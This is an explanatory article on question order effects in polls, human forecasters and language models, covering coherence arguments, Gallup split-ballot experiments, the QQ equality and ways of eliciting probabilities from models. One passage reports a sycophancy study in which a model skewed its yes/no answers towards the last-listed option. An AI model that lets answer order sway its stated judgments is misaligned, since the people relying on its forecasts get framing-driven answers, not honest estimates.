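# Question order effects when eliciting probabilities from language models and forecasters

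## What is a question order effect, and what should a coherent forecaster do?

A question order effect is a change in the answers to a question caused by its position among other questions. Pollsters have known about these effects for decades, and according to the Pew Research Center's *Question order*, a question's position can matter more than its wording. Most of what pollsters know concerns opinions, but order might similarly affect the probabilities people now get from human forecasters and from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

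In a hypothetical example, a research team asks forecasters how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm in the next ten years. The team randomly splits the forecasters into two groups, a design that survey researchers call a split ballot. Both groups answer the same two questions in the same words, but in different orders. The first group gives the probability and then names the most likely severity level (none, minor, serious or catastrophic). The second group names the most likely severity level and then gives the probability, which can be called category-first order. The mean probability is 12% in the first group and 8% in the second, so the order effect is 4 percentage points.

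Each forecaster in this example answered in only one order, so the 4-point difference is between group means and doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. With few forecasters, it could be due to chance. The comparison is fair because it uses the same question, asked first in one group and second in the other. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) measures order effects in opinion polls this way, including a 1997 poll in which Bill Clinton's and Al Gore's honesty ratings depended on whose name came first.

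### Options and evidence have an order too

The order of answer options can affect responses even when the order of questions stays the same. For example, a pollster who asks "Which is the more important problem facing the country: unemployment or crime?" can swap the two problems. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 such experiments from Gallup telephone surveys and found that an option gained 2.19 percentage points on average when the interviewer read it last. Language models can show the same effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most option-order effects were small, but gpt-5-mini leaned towards the last-listed answer by 23.3 points on yes/no questions. A severity scale is also a list of options, so a questionnaire that asks for a severity category before a probability could have both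 option-order and question-order effects. The order of the levels could affect which category is chosen, and that choice could then affect the probability.

Question order effects also differ from evidence order effects. A question order experiment isn't supposed to give people any facts, whereas an evidence order experiment does, and the puzzle is why the sequence of those facts matters. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes an experiment by Yearsley and Trueblood in which people judged a candidate more likely to win a nomination when they learned of a loss and then a win than when they learned of the win first.

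### Why coherence leaves no room for a shift

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the basic ones: every probability is between 0 and 1, a logical certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected these rules to betting. Suppose someone gives 12% to catastrophic harm, 30% to serious harm, and only 35% to "serious or catastrophic". At those prices, they would pay a total of 42 cents for separate one-dollar bets on catastrophic and serious harm, sell a one-dollar bet on "serious or catastrophic" for 35 cents, and lose 7 cents whatever happened. Even if nobody places the bets, the guaranteed loss shows that the three probabilities are inconsistent.

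For two events A and B, the rules give

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B).$$

Let A be a major AI accident and B catastrophic harm. A forecaster might give A a probability of 40%, and B a probability of 25% if A happens, which makes the probability of both 10%. If the same forecaster starts with B, giving it 12%, and then gives A five chances in six if B happens, the probability of both is still 10%. Considering A first also leaves the probability of B at 12%. If B has a probability of about 3.3% without the accident, then 25% weighted by 40%, plus 3.3% weighted by 60%, gives 12%.

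*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses a pair of questions with this structure. Models and people estimated the probability that the first player wins a game if there is no draw, and then the probability of a draw. When the researchers reversed the two questions for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the expected payoffs calculated from its answers hardly changed. We would expect this from a coherent forecaster, but it is only one check on one model.

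So far, though, the argument does not quite reach the invented example. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 12% and its absence 88% is coherent, and so is one who says 8% and 92%. The rules restrict the numbers that somebody holds at one time, and they do not forbid holding different numbers later. What rules out the shift is a further principle about change, conditionalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out: on learning some evidence, a person should move to the probability they already gave the claim on the supposition of that evidence. If H is the harm and Q is the fact that somebody asked about severity, then

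$$\frac{P(H \mid Q)}{P(\text{not } H \mid Q)} = \frac{P(Q \mid H)}{P(Q \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Being asked a question normally provides no evidence about the world, so the middle fraction is 1 and the probability does not change. To justify a fall from 12% to 8%, that fraction would have to be about 0.64. The forecaster would have to believe that research teams are about one and a half times as likely to ask about severity in worlds where no catastrophe is coming as in worlds where one is, which probably no one believes.

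The forecaster's own first answer also adds no evidence, because "minor harm is the most likely level" only describes beliefs the forecaster already holds. Learning that the harm will be minor would reduce the probability of catastrophe to nearly zero, but the forecaster has only judged that level most likely. A forecaster who lowers the probability of catastrophe because of the first answer is counting the same beliefs twice.

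If a forecaster could predict that a severity question would lower their estimate by 4 points, they should lower it by 4 points now. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this idea to test language models. It measures how well a model's starting belief alone predicts the direction in which that belief will later move. A good reasoner's starting belief should not predict the direction at all.

Wang and Busemeyer accept that ordinary probability theory cannot produce order effects by itself. To accommodate them, a theorist must add "A came before B" as an extra event, which Wang and Busemeyer think merely redescribes the data. They prefer a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics, in which answering a question changes the respondent's state of belief. This model may well describe respondents better, but that is no reason to think a forecaster should say 12% in one order and 8% in the other.

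A language model could predict text perfectly and still fail as a forecaster by changing its probabilities when the same questions are asked in a different order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that the probability of a passage is the same whether one multiplies the word-by-word probabilities forwards, backwards or in any fixed shuffled order. (The 27 small GPT-2 models that they trained to check this departed from it, slightly for backward text and badly for shuffled text.) The theorem is about a single passage, so departures from it are not question order effects. Two questionnaires with the same questions in different orders are two different passages, and nothing in the mathematics requires a model to give the same probabilities in both.

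### When a shift is legitimate

Sometimes respondents learn something from a question. A 1999 Gallup poll asked whether two disgraced baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and interviewers gave a line of background before each question. They said that Pete Rose was ineligible over charges that he gambled on baseball, and Shoeless Joe Jackson over charges that he took gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. In Wang and Busemeyer's figures, support for admitting Rose was 66% when his question came first and 54% when it came second. For Jackson, it was 48% and 36%. Whether the charges against one man should count against the other is debatable, but respondents did know more by the second question. A risk survey can also give respondents new information by accident, for instance when an early question describes a route to disaster that the forecaster had never considered.

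An earlier question can also change how people interpret a later one. Smith discusses an American experiment on legal abortion in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. Fewer people supported abortion for a woman who simply wants no more children if they had just answered a question about a serious defect in the unborn child. One explanation is that, after the question about defects, people took the second question to exclude every special circumstance because it mentioned none. Support dropped by 13.1 points among those who had approved of abortion for a defect and 12.8 points among those who had not. This fits the explanation that both groups interpreted the question differently, although the second group was small and Smith considers other explanations. Similarly, if forecasters learn what "catastrophic" covers from a severity scale, the 12% and the 8% may be answers to different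 questions.

An earlier question can also justifiably change a later answer by prompting the forecaster to think. Strict coherence demands full confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out yet, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Dutch books points out that a person who has no idea whether such a statement is true may be more reasonable at 50%. Real forecasters have not worked out everything that follows from what they know, so naming the most likely severity level might lead one to think through the accidents that would stop short of catastrophe and revise 12% to 8% for good reasons. This exception is the awkward one because the data look the same whether the forecaster moved to 8% after reflection or to match their last answer.

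The shift may depend on how people answered the earlier question, or only on their having been asked it. Smith calls the first kind a conditional order effect. When a question about marriage came before one about happiness in general, the share who called themselves very happy rose by 8.6 points among people with very happy marriages, but by only 2.7 points among the rest. In the invented example, a mean of 8% could likewise combine a large fall among forecasters who chose "minor" with no fall, or even a rise, among those who chose "catastrophic".

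### Three ways to ask a model

With a language model, the researcher also decides how much of the questionnaire the model sees at once. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three formats in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to models. They counted how many tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, each format uses for 16 questions.

| Format | What an answer can draw on | Cost of 16 questions |
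|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | Its own question | 16 requests, 4,288 input tokens |
| Successive turns | Its own question and all earlier questions and answers | 16 requests, 8,216 input tokens |
| One prompt, one structured reply | All the questions, including later ones, and the answers already written | 1 request, 723 input tokens |

When each question is asked in a separate call, the model doesn't see its earlier answers, so question order can't affect its responses. According to *SCBO* (2026), researchers usually use separate calls when they use models to predict survey answers. Separate calls are a natural baseline for the other two formats.

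Asking questions in successive turns comes closest to a telephone interview. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so the token count nearly doubles. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used this format for a set of probability questions about which of two hospital workers is the doctor. Each session was a new conversation with its own history, and the researchers varied whether one group of questions came first or last.

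The third format is tricky because the model can see the later questions when it writes its first answer. Moving the probability question to the top of the list prevents the severity answer from influencing the probability answer, but the severity question can still influence it. Postal surveys have the same property. Schwarz and Hippler (1994), in *Subsequent Questions May Influence Answers to Preceding Questions in Mail Surveys*, asked Germans how much they would donate to people suffering in Russia, with two questions about taxes and welfare before or after. By telephone, the mean was 45.22 marks when the donation question came first and 28.97 when the tax questions did. By post, where people can read ahead, the mean was low in both orders, at 21.05 marks with the donation question first and 25.66 with it last, a difference well within chance. The postal survey therefore showed no clear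 order effect, even though the tax questions had apparently lowered answers in both orders.

The parallel is imperfect because a model that writes straight through its reply cannot go back and correct an answer, as a person filling in a form can. But a model that reasons at length before replying may settle all its answers before it writes the first, in which case the printed order is weak evidence of the order in which it reached them.

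Changing the format can change answers even when the order stays the same. Kreutner and colleagues had models play American survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The largest Llama model tested reproduced the spread of real answers within subgroups about 8% better with a single prompt than with separate calls, whereas one small Gemma model did best with separate calls. These ratings are of feelings, not probabilities, but comparing one order in successive turns with another order in a single prompt still changes both the order and the format.

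### Verbalised and token probabilities

A model can write a probability in its answer, such as "12%", which is called a verbalised probability. A researcher can also read a token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a possible next piece of text, such as Yes or No. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asks for a forced choice, reads the probabilities of the two labels and rescales them to add up to one. If Yes has 0.30 and No has 0.45, the rescaled probability of Yes is 40%. The order effect is the change in this rescaled probability when the question is asked second instead of first.

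The 40% describes what the model is likely to write, not what it forecasts. If a model put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and had to answer Yes or No to whether one will happen, it could sensibly answer No every time. Its token probability for Yes would then be close to zero. In Kang's pilot, nearly all the token probabilities were close to 0 or 1, a problem known as saturation. Token probabilities are also only loosely related to stated confidence in practice. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that they accounted for just 4.9% of the variation in the confidence that a model stated in its answers.

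Token probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The change of instruction accounted for most of the effect on the comparison between the two measures. The experiment did not reorder questions, but reordering also changes the preceding text, so it could shift token probabilities without shifting the number the model would write down.

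A shift in either measure also does not show which order gives the better estimate. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 8% forecast scores 0.0064 if no catastrophe happens and 0.8464 if one does, while the 12% forecast scores 0.0144 and 0.7744. The lower forecast scores better whenever the event does not happen, however the forecaster arrived at it, so finding the better order requires answers in both orders to many questions with known outcomes.

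## What happens in surveys when two questions swap places?

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points among the answers people gave first, but only 3 points among those they gave second.

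Among people who heard Clinton's name first, Clinton scored 50% and Gore 60%. Among people who heard Gore's name first, Gore scored 68% and Clinton 57%. Gore therefore led by 10 or 11 points within each group, and both men scored higher when Gore came first. The 18-point and 3-point gaps each compare one group's rating of Clinton with the other group's rating of Gore. The 18-point gap (68% against 50%) uses the ratings people gave before hearing the other name, and the 3-point gap (60% against 57%) uses the ratings they gave after hearing it.

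Ratings like these also change from poll to poll. In a Gallup poll of 3 October 1997 cited in *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013), 56% of respondents called Clinton honest and 47% called Gore honest, although Gore had led in September. Such changes can't explain the order effect, because Gallup interviewed both halves of the September sample on the same two days. But there is little reason to treat either 50% or 57% as Clinton's real rating.

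### Moore's four patterns

The pollster David Moore reviewed experiments of this kind in 2002 and sorted the results into four patterns. He called the Clinton and Gore result a consistency effect, because the two ratings were closer together when people could compare the men. Wang and Busemeyer give data from one Gallup poll for each pattern. They leave out people with no opinion, so their Clinton and Gore percentages are higher than the ones above.

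| Pattern | Question | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (ratings converge) | Honest and trustworthy? (1997) | Clinton 53%, Gore 76% | Clinton 59%, Gore 67% |
| Contrast (ratings move apart) | Honest and trustworthy? (1995) | Gingrich 48%, Dole 69% | Gingrich 41%, Dole 71% |
| Additive (both rise) | Do many or almost all white people dislike black people, and the reverse? (1996) | White people 42%, black people 46% | White people 54%, black people 56% |
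| Subtractive (both fall) | Eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? (1999) | Rose 66%, Jackson 48% | Rose 54%, Jackson 36% |

These patterns describe results without explaining them, and some rest on thin evidence. Most of the contrast between the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole comes from Gingrich's fall. With around 400 people in each group, Dole's rise of under 3 points could easily be due to chance. The Hall of Fame poll has the problem described earlier, that interviewers gave people new facts between the questions. The additive pattern has better support, because Wang and Busemeyer found it again in a laboratory experiment with 224 people. The share who thought that many or almost all white people dislike black people rose from 31% to 54%, and the share for the reverse question rose from 39% to 54%.

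### Schuman, Presser and even-handedness

The best-known order effect comes from a 1948 survey, in which 37% of Americans said that the United States should let communist reporters in to send news home. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, as one of their many split-ballot tests of question form, wording and order, and found a considerably smaller effect.

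Schuman attributed the effect to a norm of even-handedness. People asked only about communist reporters think about communists, but if they have just demanded access for American reporters, they notice that fairness requires the same for the other side. Schuman and Jacob Ludwig applied the idea to a 1947 Gallup experiment about whether businesses and labour unions should be free to spend money on election campaigns. Support for business spending was 13.3% when that question came first and 23.6% when it followed the union question. Support for union spending fell from 23.2% when that question came first to 16.3% when it followed the business question.

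Schuman and Presser also tested the two abortion questions discussed earlier, in a 1979 survey of about 300 people. Support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children was 60.7% when that question came first and 48.1% when it followed the question about a serious defect in the baby. Support in the case of a defect was 84% when that question came first and 83% when it came second. Fairness doesn't explain this result, because the questions don't involve two rival parties to treat alike, and the order effect made the second answer less like the first.

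### How often do the classic effects reappear?

Most of this evidence came from Americans answering in English decades ago. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) repeated the campaign-spending and abortion experiments between 2013 and 2015 with 25,640 people in 12 countries. They used probability samples, which select people at random from the population, so their results represent whole countries better than results from volunteers do.

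Even-handedness can only change answers if people favour one side to begin with. In seven of the 11 samples asked the campaign-spending questions, respondents clearly favoured one side when each question came first. In six of those seven, support for the less popular side rose after the question about the more popular one, usually by 4 to 6 points. The exception was Iceland, where people preferred business spending but support for union spending didn't move. Instead, support for business spending rose by 4.3 points after the union question, the opposite of what even-handedness would suggest. In the four samples with no clear favourite, order made no detectable difference.

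The effect was also more lopsided than in 1947. The United States and Canada were the only countries where the more popular side lost support as well.

The abortion effect was more common and often larger. Support for abortion when the woman wants no more children fell significantly in 12 of 14 samples, by between 3.4 points in Sweden and 20.8 in one of two German samples. It fell 5.5 points in one of the two American samples, just short of significance, and barely changed in Japan. Japan was the only country to interview everyone face to face, and its translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of legal, so the difference may not be cultural.

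Klein and colleagues had earlier (2014) tried the question about foreign reporters in 36 samples and found a significant effect in only 36% of them. But most samples had fewer than 150 people, and the effect was clear when the researchers pooled them. Stark and colleagues think small samples explain many of the failures, which seems right because an experiment with 75 people per group will usually miss a 5-point effect.

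Stark and colleagues chose two famous examples of order effects, but they describe such effects as relatively rare in surveys generally and most likely when neighbouring questions are about the same or very similar topics. Question order changed the levels of support but left the ranking of countries nearly the same. Across countries, support for each item when it came first correlated at 0.91 or higher with support when it came second.

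### Why an earlier question changes a later answer

One explanation is that people answer based on what comes to mind, and what they have just discussed comes to mind most easily. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of Americans who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. If this explanation is right, bad memories should lower a rating, good ones should raise it, and the effect should fade as more topics come between the two questions.

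A second explanation, proposed by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless, is that respondents may either include the first topic when judging the second or exclude it. Including it produces assimilation, as when people treat Bush as part of how the country is doing. Contrast occurs when they exclude it, and the reinterpretation of the abortion question described earlier would be an example.

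This account predicts that order should matter most when one question covers part of what the other covers. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* tested this in a telephone survey of 1,699 people in Oregon and Idaho, whose answers about their state's economy changed after a similar question about their local economy. The evidence on abortion questions supports it less. When other researchers asked people why they supported or opposed abortion for a woman who wants no more children, nobody mentioned birth defects, so it isn't obvious what respondents would be excluding. Stark and colleagues also expected educated people to reinterpret questions this way more often, because they should find the mental work easier, but did not find this.

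Simple contrast might explain the abortion result instead, because wanting no more children may look like a weaker reason after a serious birth defect. This explanation requires people to consider the defect a better reason. In Denmark, however, support was 91.5% for the woman who wants no more children and 91.4% for a defect when each question came first, and the order effect was still 9.9 points. Stark and colleagues suggest that yes/no answers may be too crude to reveal the difference. A person could support abortion in both cases and still consider the defect a better reason.

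The third explanation is that people want their answers to look consistent, or fair. If so, the later answer should move towards the earlier one, and the order should make no difference when people feel the same about both topics. The campaign-spending results fit this well, but the averages would look the same if respondents were repeating their previous answer without any thought of fairness.

Recall, exclusion and consistency probably all affect answers, with different questions triggering different ones. This makes order effects hard to predict, because recall can move an answer in either direction, exclusion moves it away from the earlier topic, and consistency moves it toward that topic.

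### A regularity beneath the order effects

For all this variety, there is one quantity that order seems to leave alone. Suppose that one group answers yes/no question A and then B, and another answers B and then A. The QQ equality (for "quantum question") is

$$p(A_yB_n)+p(A_nB_y)=p(B_yA_n)+p(B_nA_y),$$

where the letters follow the order of asking and the subscripts mean yes and no. Each side is the share of people whose two answers differ. The equality allows the yes share for each question to change with the order, as long as the share of mixed answers stays the same.

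In the Clinton and Gore poll, leaving out people with no opinion, the share who called only one of the two men honest was nearly the same in both orders. It was 22.1% with Clinton first (4.47% only Clinton, 17.67% only Gore) and 22.5% with Gore first (2.55% only Clinton, 19.91% only Gore). The order made more difference among people who gave the same answer for both men. The share who called both honest was 49.0% with Clinton first and 56.3% with Gore first, while the share who called neither honest was 28.9% with Clinton first and 21.3% with Gore first.

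A match this close is partly luck. With about 440 people per group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly 3 points between two equal shares, so one poll can't establish the rule. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) therefore tested it on 72 datasets in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. According to *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), 70 of these were national field experiments with 651 to 3,006 participants each. Most of the datasets had significant order effects, but the rule still held closely across them.

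The equality has known exceptions. Inside Science reported that it failed, as the researchers expected, in a survey that put a third question between the two. It also fails in the Hall of Fame poll, where 34% gave mixed answers with Rose first and 19% with Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the background information that interviewers read out, because their derivation assumes that only the previous question changes the context. The explanation is reasonable, but they offered it years after Moore published the figures.

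### The quantum model

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from their quantum model before testing it. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In the model, a person's state of belief is an arrow of length one. Each question is a pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no, and different questions can have axes at different angles. The probability of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis. After the person answers, the arrow rotates onto the axis for that answer, and the next question starts from there.

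In the simplest example, the arrow's shadow has length 0.8367 on the axis for "Clinton is honest" and 0.9789 on the axis for "Gore is honest". Squaring these lengths gives a 70% chance of a yes for Clinton and 96% for Gore when each question comes first. The Clinton axes are at 45 degrees to the Gore axes, so answering either question leaves the arrow at 45 degrees to both axes for the other. The 26-point gap therefore disappears when each question comes second, because the chance of a yes is 50% for both men.

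The example also shows where the QQ equality comes from. If the angle between the two yes axes were 30 degrees, a person who had answered one question would have a 25% chance of giving the opposite answer to the other, whether the first answer was yes or no. This chance is the same in both orders, so a quarter of people would give mixed answers whichever question came first. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality holds in any number of dimensions.

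The two-dimensional version does not fit the real poll. It requires the chance of a yes on Gore after a yes on Clinton to equal the chance of a yes on Clinton after a yes on Gore, but the published shares give about 92% and 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) notes more generally that data can satisfy the QQ equality and still violate stricter equations that the simplest quantum models must satisfy. A model with more dimensions avoids the problem but makes fewer predictions.

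Memory is a harder problem for the quantum model. If Gallup had asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, most people would presumably have repeated their first answer. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, showed that the conventional quantum model can't produce both this repetition and order effects, because answering about Gore moves the arrow off the Clinton axis. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, put repeated questions to 325 people and argued that the results supported the model. But Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, accept that it doesn't adequately account for memory of earlier answers, and they turn to more general quantum models. These can accommodate memory,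 but Kang notes that some of them violate the QQ equality, so the equality is no longer an automatic prediction.

### Ordinary probability can do it too

Kang, who has since applied the equality to language models, proves that a very simple classical model also satisfies it. Suppose each person repeats their first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If *a* and *b* are the yes shares for A and B when each comes first, the share of mixed answers is

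$$(1-r)\,[\,a(1-b)+b(1-a)\,].$$

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the QQ equality holds exactly. For example, if Clinton gets 50% and Gore gets 70% when each comes first, and half of the respondents repeat their first answer, then both get 60% when they come second, and 25% of people give mixed answers in either order. A large order effect can therefore satisfy the QQ equality without any quantum process.

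This model fails as a description of people. It can only pull two ratings together, so it can't produce Moore's other three patterns. It also predicts bigger order effects when the first-position ratings are further apart, but Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in their data (a correlation of 0.04). The model is still useful as a counterexample, because it shows that the QQ equality alone can't establish that human judgment follows quantum rules. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* answers Wang and colleagues with a broader class of models in which people repeat their choices.

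Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, turn the recall explanation into another classical model. People estimate a probability by sampling memories and counting how many fit. Memories they have just counted for question A are easier to draw again for question B. If people never misread a memory, asking about A first changes the estimate for B by

$$s\,[\,P(A \text{ and } B)-P(A)\,P(B)\,],$$

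where *s* is the strength of the priming. This can be applied to the AI forecaster from earlier, who gave a major accident 40%, catastrophic harm 12% and both together 10%. The bracket is 5.2 points, so with *s* at one half, asking about the accident first would raise catastrophic harm from 12% to 14.6%. The value of *s* is invented, but the example shows how mere recall could move a probability that coherence says should stay put.

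Costello and Watts's model satisfies the QQ equality. It also explains why, on average, people's estimates for "A" and "B" tend to add up to the same total as their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B", which the quantum model can't do when order matters. But its formula shifts A and B by the same amount in the same direction. This fits the poll on racial hostility, where both answers rose by 10 to 12 points, but not the Clinton and Gore poll, where one rose and the other fell. None of these models accounts for everything that surveys have found.

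### From shares of people to probabilities

Costello and Watts connect their model to surveys by assuming that a person's chance of saying yes is proportional to the probability they have in mind. The polls can't test that assumption because they recorded only yes or no. Clinton's rise from 50% to 57% could mean that 7% of people changed their minds completely, or that everyone's estimate rose slightly, enough to change some answers from no to yes.

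Suppose respondents privately rate Clinton's honesty from 0 to 100 and say yes above 50. If their ratings are spread evenly between 40 and 60, raising every rating by 1.4 points would add 7 percentage points to the yes share. If the ratings are spread evenly over the whole scale, the same increase would take a shift of 7 points. A forecaster whose probability of a catastrophe falls from 12% to 8% would presumably answer no both times when asked whether it will happen, so a yes/no poll would miss the change.

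Most of the items, such as whether Clinton was trustworthy or who belongs in the Hall of Fame, also have no true answer, so nobody can score the two orders for accuracy. The racial-hostility questions are closest to a forecast because they ask how common something is. But respondents chose between "only a few", "many" and "almost all", so a 12-point rise in the share choosing the higher categories can't be converted into a change in anyone's estimate. The surveys give good reason to expect that order can affect probabilities, but measuring by how much requires experiments that elicit numerical probabilities.

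## Does picking the most likely answer first change a person's later probabilities?

An experiment in Ronis and Yates (1987), *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, comes close to testing category-first order on real forecasts. Students answered questions about upcoming basketball games and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Some students picked an answer and then gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it was right. Others saw one answer already circled and gave the probability that it was right. If a student gave the circled answer 30%, the researchers counted that as 70% for the other answer.

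Ronis and Yates expected choosing an answer first to raise confidence, because people tend to like an option more once they have picked it, but the opposite happened. *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments* (Chow, 1999) reports that, among 128 students, those who chose first gave probabilities that exceeded their share of correct answers by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 16.5 points for those who did not choose.

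The 6.7-point gap combines any benefit of choosing an answer with the harm done by the circle. Students given a circled answer knew that a coin toss had picked it, but they still gave it higher probabilities than the choosers did, perhaps because they suspected a hint or thought less about the other answer. Choosers also got more answers right, which lowers overconfidence even if nobody states a lower probability.

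*The effect of choosing on confidence in choice* (Sniezek, Paese and Switzer, 1990) added a group that saw no circle. The 104 students were given general knowledge questions, and the choosers were again the least overconfident. But students in the new group estimated their chance of getting each question right without answering it, which is a different judgment from the probability that a particular answer is correct.

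Two later experiments had conflicting results. In 1998, Scherer and De La Castro found that choosers were more overconfident than students who judged a circled answer. Chow suspected that choosing raises confidence only when people feel that their self-image is at stake, and checked this by varying what students believed about the test. Choosers were instead less overconfident than the others when their self-image was at stake, and there was no significant difference when it was not. Three of the four experiments therefore favour choosing first. However, a forecaster who gives a probability without naming a category normally starts from a blank box, and none of the four experiments cleanly compares choosing first with that.

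### Choosing a direction, then rating confidence

Kvam, Pleskac, Yu and Busemeyer (2015) had a better comparison, although their task was far from forecasting. Nine people watched dots on a screen. Between 2% and 16% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. A tone sounded after half a second. In half of the blocks of trials, people then clicked a mouse button to choose left or right. In the other half, they clicked a button the researchers had specified in advance, so they made the same kind of movement without deciding anything. The dots kept moving, and up to a second and a half later people rated their confidence from 0 (certain left) to 100 (certain right).

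Each person completed 112 blocks of 24 trials. *Comparison of Markov versus quantum dynamical models of human decision making* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac) reports that, on average, ratings were less extreme and more accurate after a choice than after the meaningless click. Six of the nine people showed the effect individually. The text of a news article, *New model describes cognitive decision making as the collapse of a quantum* (Packham, 2015), gives the opposite direction, but the abstract reprinted beneath it matches the researchers' finding. The effect may vary, since *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* describes an earlier decision as strengthening or weakening confidence depending on how much time passes before the rating.

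The standard theory of such tasks, a Markov random walk, rules out this effect. In that theory, evidence moves a person's belief up and down a scale, and answering a question reports the current position without changing it. Suppose that people choose "right" on 60% of trials and later give a rating above 90 on 30% of those. They choose "left" on the other 40%, and later give a rating above 90 on 5% of those. Ratings above 90 then occur on 18% plus 2%, or 20%, of all trials with a choice. If choosing doesn't change the belief, they should also occur on 20% of the trials without a choice.

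Kvam and colleagues prefer a quantum model, related to the one for opinion polls. In this model, a belief has no definite position until somebody asks about it, and each possible rating has an amplitude, a number whose square gives a probability. Suppose a rating has an amplitude of 0.3 through "right" and 0.2 through "left". After a choice, the two routes are separate, so the rating's probability is 0.3² + 0.2², or 13%. Without a choice, the amplitudes add before squaring, giving 0.5², or 25%. A choice could make extreme ratings rarer in this way.

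A more ordinary explanation is that deciding takes effort, so people take in less of what the dots do next. The meaningless click controls for moving a finger but not for deciding. The Markov prediction depends on this not happening, because it assumes that the dots alone, and not the kind of response, determine how belief changes after the first tone (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019, *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*). The effect therefore doesn't require quantum mathematics, although the quantum model fit better for seven of the nine people and beat Markov models that the researchers had adjusted to produce the effect.

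The 2019 paper also reports an experiment in which the first response was a number. Eleven people each did about 1,000 trials, and the researchers compared ratings at 1.5 seconds with and without an earlier rating at half a second. Overall, the earlier rating made a significant difference only at the hardest level, when 2% of the dots moved together, and only three people showed an effect at the harder levels. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that a binary decision commits people more strongly than a probability does. If they are right, naming a category could change a later probability more than stating another probability would. But the two experiments used different people and different timing.

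### Estimates pushed away from a boundary

The evidence points the other way when people estimate a quantity after categorizing it. Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, showed five people a set of tilted lines. The participants judged whether the overall tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of a marked boundary, then turned a reference line to match it. Their estimates were too far from the boundary, on the side they had just picked. The error was larger when the overall tilt was close to the boundary and when the lines' tilts varied more.

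Luu and Stocker explain this by supposing that people treat their own judgment as a fact. For example, someone might believe that the tilt is anywhere between 5 degrees anticlockwise and 15 degrees clockwise, with every angle equally likely, so their best estimate is 5 degrees clockwise. After answering "clockwise", they drop the anticlockwise possibilities, which leaves a range from 0 to 15 degrees clockwise and a best estimate of 7.5.

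To test this, Luu and Stocker told people the correct category at the start of each trial instead of asking for it. The same five people did this version and a version in which they judged the category themselves, and the errors were similar in both. If Luu and Stocker are right, people make the mistake described earlier of treating their own answer as new evidence. (Researchers can make a similar comparison with a language model by showing it either its own earlier choice or someone else's.)

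The effect may occur even when people aren't asked the category question. Luu and Stocker reanalysed another laboratory's experiment in which people only estimated the direction of moving dots, with a boundary on the screen. The estimates still clustered on either side of the boundary. In a version where people did judge the category but the boundary then disappeared, the two clusters merged. By analogy, forecasters who read ahead to a severity scale might privately sort the outcome into a level. This is one way a later question could affect an earlier answer, as in the postal survey.

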